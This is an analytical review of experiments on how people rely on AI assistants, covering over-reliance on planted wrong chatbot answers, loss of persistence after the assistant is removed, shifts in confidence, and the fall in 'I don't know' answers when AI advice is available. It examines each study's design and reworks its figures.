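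Balog and colleagues treat a move away from the top-ranked film as a worse choice, which depends heavily on the ranking being accurate. Even without explanations, people picked the top film only 43% of the time, when chance would give 33%. The experiment also doesn't separate learning from the explanations from being swayed by them. The listed merits were real opinions from real reviews, and someone who assumes that the list is a fair sample should prefer a film with four merits and no faults. The researchers manipulated participants through what they left out, which participants had no way of seeing. The experiment recorded only what people chose, not how much they expected to enjoy it or how sure they were.

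Other experiments provide good evidence that recommendations help. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) ran a large online experiment on when ratings lead consumers to products that suit them. Displaying ratings steered people towards the better product where they agreed on which one that was. Ratings brought no benefit where tastes differed, because an average can then describe nobody's opinion, as when half the audience gives a film 5 stars and the other half gives it 1. Filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations restored the benefit in these markets. A personal prediction can therefore contain information that a public average lacks, and people do better when they use it. They may not have learned anything about the product, though, because someone who followed a good recommendation blindly would have done just as well.

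## What people expect of an assistant, and of themselves, after using one

Blindly following good recommendations works only while they are available. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a chatbot for part of a session of about 15 minutes, then took it away and recorded how people did on the next three problems and how often they gave up.

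### Three problems without the assistant

In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems online, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12 problems, 191 participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems, although the instructions had mentioned that the chatbot would be missing for some problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. They could also press a "skip" button, which Liu and colleagues treat as giving up. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so skipping didn't reduce it.

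The second experiment (667 people) began with three easy fraction problems that everyone solved unaided. The control group now had a sidebar too, showing worked solutions they had just seen, and it disappeared when the chatbot did. The third experiment (201 people) used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American university entrance test. Here an answer within five seconds also counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

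| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed (AI group / control) | 185 / 120 | 308 / 277 | 85 / 83 |
| Problems between pretest and final test | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Final problems solved (AI group / control) | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Final problems skipped (AI group / control) | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap in accuracy and the weakest design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with GPT-5 could solve that many without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the excluded people had solved none of the final problems, both full groups would have scored about 55%.

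Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw. In the later experiments, they instead excluded people based on the unaided pretest, and in the second experiment the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The accuracy gap in that experiment shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The best evidence of giving up therefore comes from the reading experiment, which is also the smallest. Its AI group skipped about 20 problems in total, and its control group skipped two or three. The difference is statistically significant, but seven people skipping every problem would be enough to produce it.

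### Changed expectations or missed practice

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to think tasks should take less time, so unaided work feels harder. Each use of the AI would then make the next more tempting. People who never struggle alone may also not learn what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments didn't measure how much effort people expected to need or how much they believed in their own ability, so both explanations are guesses based on the skip rates.

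Fatigue can't explain the results. The control group had done more work before the final problems, so fatigue should have made them give up more often.

Practice is a much stronger alternative explanation. By the final test, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems on their own, while many people in the AI group had worked through almost none. One of the three final problems was also identical to an earlier one. These advantages would put the control group ahead even if the chatbot had done no harm. Lack of practice could also explain some of the skipping, since someone who can't remember how to divide fractions has little to type in. Liu and colleagues instead regard a skip as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability, because a wrong guess carried no penalty.

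A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would help to settle this. If it did as badly as the AI group, the experiments would mainly show that practice helps. The pretest can't replace such a group. People who had used the chatbot to get answers solved 11 percentage points fewer of the final problems than of the pretest problems, but each pretest problem took one step, while one of the three final problems took two and another took three.

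The distinction may not matter much for a pupil, who also misses practice when a chatbot does the homework. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of the chatbot set up as a tutor reduced the harm. For an adult who could already do the task, a lasting loss of willingness to try would be the more worrying result, but there is less evidence for it.

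Contrast could also explain the skipping. Losing a useful tool is annoying, and annoyed people may skip a problem regardless of how much work they expect it to take. Taking away the control group's sidebar was meant to even this out, but losing a panel of solutions they had already read was probably less annoying. Contrast is close to Liu and colleagues' own account, because in both cases the work feels harder compared with what came before. But annoyance should fade after a few problems, whereas a changed idea of how much effort fractions deserve should last until the next day. The experiments can't distinguish the two explanations because they gave people only three problems, straight away.

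How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they went on to solve 65% of the final problems and skip 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people who asked for them may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. That was probably true of the people in the AI group who hadn't used the chatbot at all, though three easy pretest problems didn't pick it up. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, and the chatbot can hardly have caused that difference, since they didn't use it.

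### Confidence before and after advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch had people plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. Everyone received the same advice from GPT-4. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

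In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. They asked for it on 81% of the plans, more often when they had confidence in the AI and less often when they had confidence in themselves. Afterwards, those who had asked for advice had gained more confidence in the AI, and those who had declined it had gained more confidence in themselves.

None of this shows that the advice changed anybody's confidence. A man who goes camping every summer might turn down the advice, find the plan easy to write and end up surer of himself, but he might well have ended up just as sure if he had seen the advice. The analysis adjusted for people's starting ratings, but those ratings don't show why someone felt confident or why they declined the advice.

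In the second study, 300 people had no choice about whether to receive advice. For the two middle events, 146 people picked at random received it and the other 154 did not. Nobody received any for the first and last events. Because the advice was assigned at random, a later difference in confidence between the groups can be attributed to it, within the usual margin of error.

Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation for people who started with average confidence, and by more for those who started out doubtful.

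Colombatto and colleagues' result for self-confidence is less clear than they suggest. The estimated effect of advice was zero for a person with average self-confidence at the start. They conclude that advice raises self-confidence because the ratings before and after were more weakly linked with advice than without it (slopes of 0.68 and 0.79, p = 0.042). Taken at face value, these slopes mean that an unsure planner ended up slightly more confident than a similar person without advice, and a confident planner slightly less. Advice would therefore have narrowed the differences in self-confidence between people, perhaps because the list reassured some and reminded others of things they had forgotten.

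People who declined advice in the first study became more confident in themselves, but people who weren't given any in the second study did not. The gain seems to have come from declining the advice, or from the sort of person who declines it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may have taken their success as proof that they didn't need help, or convinced themselves that they were sure to justify refusing it.

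Any effect the advice had on confidence did not carry over to later events. Before the last event, people who had received advice on the previous two were no more or less confident in themselves than people who had received none, and their confidence in the AI didn't differ reliably either. Advice on two unrelated events may be too little to change anyone's general opinion. Still, this result counts against one of the two mechanisms that Liu and colleagues propose, that a short session with a chatbot changes what people think of their own abilities.

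The researchers had also removed a few important steps from the advice without telling anyone. In the second study, people who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. This looks like a mild case of premature closure, in which people assume a long, tidy list is complete. Yet their plans were better overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people who planned alone. ChatGPT scored the plans, however, and anyone who copied a detailed list would do well. Someone organising a dinner party would be right to take the advice and then spend a minute considering what it had left out.

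### Judging an assistant by a few answers

Nobody can try out a chatbot on everything they might ask it, so people extrapolate from the few things they see it get right or wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this extrapolation the *human generalization function*. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such cases across 79 kinds of task.

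For most pairs of questions, knowing how a model answered one didn't change what people expected of it on the other. Knowing that a model can answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't change what people think of its arithmetic. When people did change their expectations, the changes were regular enough for software to predict many of them from the text of the two questions. The predictions also suggested that a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one.

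One of their examples shows how this leads to misplaced trust. People saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly answer an economics question about income, spending and saving. They became more confident that it could also work out

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The answer is −3, and Llama-2 got it wrong, though it could answer the economics question. A person who can calculate how a household divides its extra income can normally add and subtract, so inferring one ability from the other would have been sound with a human economist. A user who had checked Llama-2 on the economics question and then trusted it with the sum would have over-relied on it because of the check.

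A better model can therefore cause more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users soon see the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it makes no errors, but they assume the second can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. It will also answer twice as many kinds of question correctly as the first model, so whether users are worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

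Vafa and colleagues looked for the same pattern in eight real models. GPT-4 scored best when the imagined user needed only a better-than-even chance of a right answer, and worst when the user demanded 99% confidence. But the scores in that test ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they relied on software estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, so the economics example is more convincing than the ranking.

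Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that these errors come from human projection, the assumption that what is hard for humans is hard for an AI. They tested this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them and adult volunteers 67%, but ChatGPT failed easy problems about as often as hard ones. People still expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as predictions about another person, so they didn't treat it entirely like a human. They also lowered their opinion of it more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

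Models have become far better at school mathematics since then, so these particular failures are out of date, but people may still project human abilities onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project human choices onto AI as well. Their predictions of what an AI would choose were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

Experience doesn't always correct the error. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems came from an easy set, where humans got 78% right and the AI got 66%. The other half came from a hard set, where humans got 23% right and the AI again got 66%. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems from each set. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard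 ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the instructions as "doing" things, 34% of people gave it everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% did. Some of these people probably saw misleading results by chance. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly would see about 12 successes from the humans and 10 from the AI, a difference that chance could easily reverse. But chance should affect both groups equally, which suggests that the human-like presentation caused the gap between them. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after they had seen evidence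 that they didn't.

Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. To illustrate the design, they describe two useless replies to a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. The more reasonable one explains where in the car to put the seat, and the stranger one recommends baby food. Later, 49% of the people who saw the more reasonable kind of mistake chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind.

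The parents' extra loss of trust in Dewey was a mistake only in hindsight. Dreyfuss and Raux regard it as a mistake because Dewey's answers are mostly good, but the parents had seen only failures. People would also soon stop trusting a stranger who answered a question about car seats with a brand of baby food.

### Habits that form within a few sessions

All of these experiments collected their data within a single session, apart from a record of which parents later visited Dewey. Logs of real conversations cover months, but they don't record what users believed. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users of WildChat, which gave free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. They separated the task in each session's first message from the wording around it. In "could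 you please write me a poem about autumn", for example, the task is "a poem about autumn" and the rest is wording.

Users settled on a small set of phrases within a few sessions and kept using them for many kinds of tasks. Wording from their early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often than other wording. Users who varied their wording more at the start kept using the service for longer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that early attempts shape later ones, but note that their data can't establish cause. People also bring habits with them. Someone who writes "could you please" in every email will write it in the first session and the fiftieth, even if the early sessions have no effect on the later ones. Curious people may both experiment more and keep using the assistant longer.

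Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found more support for this second explanation in six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than light users, but they had done so from early on. Individuals changed very little over time. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, about a tenth as large as the differences between heavy and light users. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat attracts unusually skilled users, so its logs are a poor guide to the average person. Even so, users in both datasets mostly continued as they began.

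People who keep asking an assistant for the same things in the same way have few chances to discover that it is better or worse than they thought, though a new model may provide one. When GPT-4 became available on WildChat, users who moved to it from GPT-3.5 began to vary their wording again. But these users had chosen to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment.

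## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

People have little reason to check a chatbot's next answer if it has nearly always been right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when that answer is wrong. They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult if they wanted, and secretly made it wrong about half the time. The three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle.

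The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that the first answer needs checking. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items of this kind because many people know the originals.

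The chatbot was ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it appeared in a window beside the puzzle. People could ignore it, ask it about the puzzle or talk to it about anything else. Hidden instructions gave the model a randomly chosen answer to use if someone asked about the puzzle, either the correct one or the tempting wrong one. In both cases the chatbot answered confidently, with a short explanation. People then typed in their own answer.

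### What wrong advice did

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

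The figure of 79.8% makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The random assignment allows a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If it made a difference only on the 52.8% where people asked for it, it lowered accuracy there by about 27 points. So for every 100 times someone consulted a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended with its wrong answer, but some 53 would have ended in a mistake without it. The other 27 were over-reliance. (The assumption looks safe, because the figures imply that people who left the chat closed solved about 45%, much like the people who had no chatbot.)

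After the last puzzle, people rated their overall confidence in their answers. Confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Part of this difference was justified, since the chatbot group solved about 51% of its puzzles and the control group 45.8%. But the chatbot group was also more overconfident: its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 in the control group. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

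### A deadline, then money and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for six puzzles and worked without it on one, at a random position, to measure their unaided accuracy. For 228 of them, each puzzle had a 30-second limit, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People under a deadline consulted the chatbot slightly less than those without one (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. They followed its wrong advice about as often. Under the deadline, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct assistant reduces the effect of time pressure. That is true of its regular users, who did far better than people working alone with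 unlimited time. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and counted everyone who had access, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on puzzles where the chatbot was right, exactly as much as on puzzles people attempted without a chatbot.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212, the control group, got neither the money nor the feedback. People who got both overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice a little more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

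Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their data which of the two mattered. Unaided accuracy also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%, which probably explains many of the extra overrides, since someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need to distrust chatbots to reject an answer of 10 cents. In the film quiz in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), small payments also increased overrides but did not restore people's readiness to leave a question unanswered.

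In the pooled data, people were more likely to resist wrong advice if they trusted AI less, scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or had a greater liking for effortful thought, which psychologists call *need for cognition*. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than replacing it with the right one were about four times as high. In the first experiment, people with a high need for closure opened the chat no more often than others, but they followed its advice more when they did.

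The traits are less informative than they look. People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to solve these puzzles without help, so they may have had the answer before the chatbot gave its own. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so having followed the chatbot might have influenced their ratings.

### How often the assistant has to be right

Whether access to such a chatbot helps depends on how often it is right. If that share is *p*, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, then

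average accuracy = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals the unaided 45.8% when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 ÷ 39.5 = 0.36

Access to the chatbot therefore raises average accuracy once the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is low because right advice added 25.2 percentage points to accuracy, while wrong advice took away only 14.3, since many people would have been wrong without it. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people with access to it would solve 67% of the puzzles.

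| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who had money and feedback needed a better chatbot to benefit, because they had more right answers of their own to lose. Their 53% is a rough figure because it depends on one unaided puzzle per person. With the margin of error from that puzzle alone, the figure could be anywhere from 34% to 71%.

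The calculation assumes that people would treat a better or worse chatbot in the same way, but they would probably consult one that was right 95% of the time more often and check it less. Each error would then do more damage, although there would be far fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that the errors fall on puzzles at random. If a chatbot failed mainly on questions that people find easy, as ChatGPT sometimes did in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics test, it would need a higher success rate to be worth having.

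Finally, the calculation gives a lost right answer the same weight as a gained one. If losing one counted three times as much as gaining one, as it might for a drug dose, the break-even point in the first experiment would rise from 36% to 63%.

Shaw and Nave set how often the chatbot was wrong, so the drop to 31.5% measures *vulnerability*, the damage a wrong answer does when a user receives one. Net harm also depends on how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use, which an experiment with planted errors can't measure. Current models rarely fail on puzzles like the bat and ball unless instructed to. Even with this many planted errors, the group with the chatbot solved more puzzles than the group without it.

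### Surrender or sensible delegation

Shaw and Nave interpret the results using a theory, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that neither intuition nor deliberation decides the answer. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, an older term for handing over a limited task while staying in charge of the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

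The distinction between surrender and offloading concerns what goes on in a person's mind, but Shaw and Nave classify people by their answers. Across the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. People rejected its answer and gave the right one 19.7% of the time, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

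This scoring fits the definitions badly. If a woman thinks of 10 cents herself and the chatbot then gives the same answer, she counts as having surrendered, though the answer was her own. A man who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing also counts as having surrendered. Someone who ignores the reply and does the sum on paper counts as having offloaded, though he did all the work. Asking people for an answer before they consulted the chatbot would have identified cases like the woman's, and asking them to justify their final answer would have given some idea of how much they had checked.

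The puzzles make this problem worse because they are designed to mislead. When the chatbot was wrong, it always gave the tempting answer, which many people would already have had in mind, and a second opinion that agrees is a natural reason to stop thinking. If it had replied that the ball cost 37 cents, more people would probably have noticed the mistake. The fall below the unaided score is therefore better evidence for Shaw and Nave's claim than the 73.2%. It shows that wrong advice led people to miss puzzles they would otherwise have solved, whatever they were thinking at the time.

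Deferring to the chatbot may also have been reasonable. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a standard view that people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the tool with their confidence in themselves. Someone who expects to solve fewer than half the puzzles, and knows ChatGPT as usually right about such things, should take its answer. Participants in the first two experiments could not have learned that this version was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy, so surrender in their sense does not always involve over-reliance. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

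Shaw pointed out on the same call, however, that a little checking would have exposed the wrong answers. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a few seconds, so people could have detected the errors. The objection has some force, but in the first two experiments people earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so they had little reason to check. When Shaw and Nave offered money and feedback, people caught twice as many errors, which fits the account of checking as a choice about effort. Twenty cents is still a small stake, and the experiments can't show what people would do when their savings or health were at risk.

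Shaw and Nave also argue that if people defer because they think the chatbot is accurate, seeing its errors should make them defer less. In the third experiment it did, but people who received money and feedback still adopted the chatbot's answer in 57.9% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. However, someone who consults the chatbot on three of the six puzzles will see only one or two wrong answers, and that shouldn't make a person with months of good experience of ChatGPT abandon it.

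Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with help from an AI model, objects that none of the theory's predictions would distinguish surrender from automation bias. The objection seems right for these experiments, because a pilot who trusts a false alarm also fails to check it and does worse than he would have alone. Shaw and Nave argue in their paper that automation bias refers to particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating, but they did not measure deliberation directly.

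Other researchers have adopted the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why mathematics learners retained less after generative AI arrived, although calculators and search engines had caused no such loss. Learners who hand over the reasoning itself should learn less, but missed practice, which also complicates Liu and colleagues' experiments, would lower retention even among learners who read every answer critically.

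### Learning the assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback with no money at stake. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, which let the researchers measure how much influence it still had.

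In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with a chatbot. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% adopted the chatbot's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Another 128 students did the same without feedback, and the chatbot's earlier accuracy made little difference, with figures of 90%, 88% and 89%. The instructions had told students that the chatbot might not always be correct, but this general warning did not have the same effect as feedback.

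A larger experiment assigned feedback at random and used a harder final test. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who held full conversations and received feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of 67% if it had been right on the first four questions and 21% if it had been wrong on them. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

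Feedback therefore protected students from the bad chatbot but made them more likely to be misled by the good one. Their trust was reasonable, since the good chatbot had answered four questions out of four correctly before the fifth. But feedback works best when an assistant is often wrong, and it may make a reliable assistant's rare errors harder to catch. These chatbots were also set up to win an argument, unlike Shaw and Nave's, so the percentages probably overstate how much an ordinary reply would sway people.

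Jones and colleagues note that quick, clear feedback is uncommon outside the laboratory. A person who follows a chatbot's advice on a career or a diet may wait months for a result, which could have other causes. Someone who asks about a historical dispute or a quarrel with a friend may never learn the correct answer.

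## A film quiz in which people stopped saying "I don't know"

People who cannot check an answer can still decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not count such replies in their puzzle experiments, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro made them the main outcome of the film quiz in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Their five experiments (1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4) had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone typed answers to the same six questions and could leave any of them blank or write that they didn't know.

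By contrast, in the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues let people choose "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and scored it as wrong.

### Why the advice had to be wrong

People with a good assistant might say "I don't know" less often simply because they knew more. To rule out this explanation, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the assistant was likely to get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in "Asterix and Obelix", the colour of the turtle in the animated film "Momo" and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy "Like a Cat on a Highway". Language models learn largely from text, so they are likely to have missed details that appear only on screen, and may invent plausible ones.

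The assistant ran on Step 3.5 Flash, a model that is good at mathematics but weak at recalling facts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) reports a score of 85.4% on olympiad mathematics problems. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an early version without the final stages of training scored 31.6%. In the film quiz, the assistant's replies put a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on the bow of the pirates' ship, where the researchers were looking for a sea monster or a griffin. Another reply had Monica Bellucci playing Monica and driving an Alfa Romeo, but the actress is Paola Cortellesi and the car is a Toyota.

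### Answers in place of blanks

In Study 1a, 314 people took the quiz, and a randomly chosen group could send each question to the model. People without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and people with it on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so for Study 1b (310 people) the researchers stored three wrong replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. People in this study suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it. The later experiments used the same stored replies.

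Two of the researchers sorted the typed answers by hand. They counted blanks, admissions of ignorance and random typing as suspended judgment, and a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. Some of the blanks may have been laziness, since participants received a flat 30 pence and could finish sooner by leaving boxes empty. Lazy participants with AI could copy its reply instead. But in the later experiments, among people without AI, those paid for correct answers left at least as many questions unanswered as those who weren't, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

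In Study 2, 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those with no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10.0% right. Wrong answers made up 55% of the total without AI and 89% with it. Slightly less than half of that increase came from fewer suspended answers, and the rest came from fewer correct ones.

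Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people have a threshold for how sure they must be before answering, and that a fluent reply from an AI lowers it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and the advice raises people's confidence above it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare equally confident people with and without AI advice, and see whether those with it are more likely to answer.

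*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence, but the two results come from different experiments. "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1% in Study 2, the only experiment that measured confidence.

The confidence question may have lowered the starting point, because people can guess freely if they can then say they were guessing. When the researchers dropped that question in Study 3, unpaid people without AI suspended judgment on 32% of the questions. The participants were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a small change to a form can nearly halve how often people suspend judgment, even without AI.

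### Ten cents for a right answer

In Studies 2 to 4, about half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for suspending judgment. In Studies 3 and 4, the rule also appeared beside every question.

To work out what people earned, we need the share of wrong answers. That depends on whether the published share of correct answers refers to all six questions or only to those a person answered. Under the second method, anyone who answered nothing would have no score and would drop out of the analysis. Yet the analyses of correct answers cover every participant but one, although some groups suspended judgment on about 40% of the questions. The share is therefore almost certainly out of all six, which gives

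share wrong = 1 − share correct − share suspended

average earnings per question = 10 cents × (share correct − share wrong)

| Paid group | Correct | Suspended | Wrong | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 33.4% | 21.1% | 45.5% | −1.2 cents |
| Study 2, AI | 17.3% | 1.8% | 80.9% | −6.4 cents |
| Study 3, no AI | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% | −0.6 cents |
| Study 3, AI | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% | −6.0 cents |
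| Study 4, no AI | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% | −0.7 cents |
| Study 4, AI | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% | −6.4 cents |

Over the whole quiz, the average participant lost between 3 and 7 cents without AI and between 36 and 39 cents with it. Someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing and beaten the average of every group. So people answered too readily even without AI. When they answered, they were right 42% to 45% of the time, but needed 50% to break even.

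Giving a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" costs 10 cents, and giving a wrong answer instead of a right one costs 20. In Study 3, access to AI cost people 5.5 cents per question, with 3.3 cents coming from fewer "I don't know" answers and 2.2 cents from fewer correct ones. The split was similar in Study 4. In Study 2, where people had said "I don't know" less often to begin with, most of the loss came from fewer correct answers.

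Payment improved the results of people with AI. Their share of correct answers rose from 10.0% to 17.3% in Study 2, from 10.5% to 16.0% in Study 3 and from 7.2% to 14.3% in Study 4. They also asked for advice less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). Among people without AI, payment raised the share only in Study 2. (One sentence about Study 4 in the paper has this the wrong way round.) The researchers didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the extra correct answers may have come from a web search or another chatbot.

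Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that payment would make people suspend judgment more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments confirmed this prediction. In Study 3, payment raised the share of suspended answers by 8.9 percentage points without AI and by 6.2 with it. The 2.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so AI may still have weakened the effect considerably. AI did not remove the effect, because people with AI in Studies 3 and 4 clearly suspended judgment more often when mistakes cost them money.

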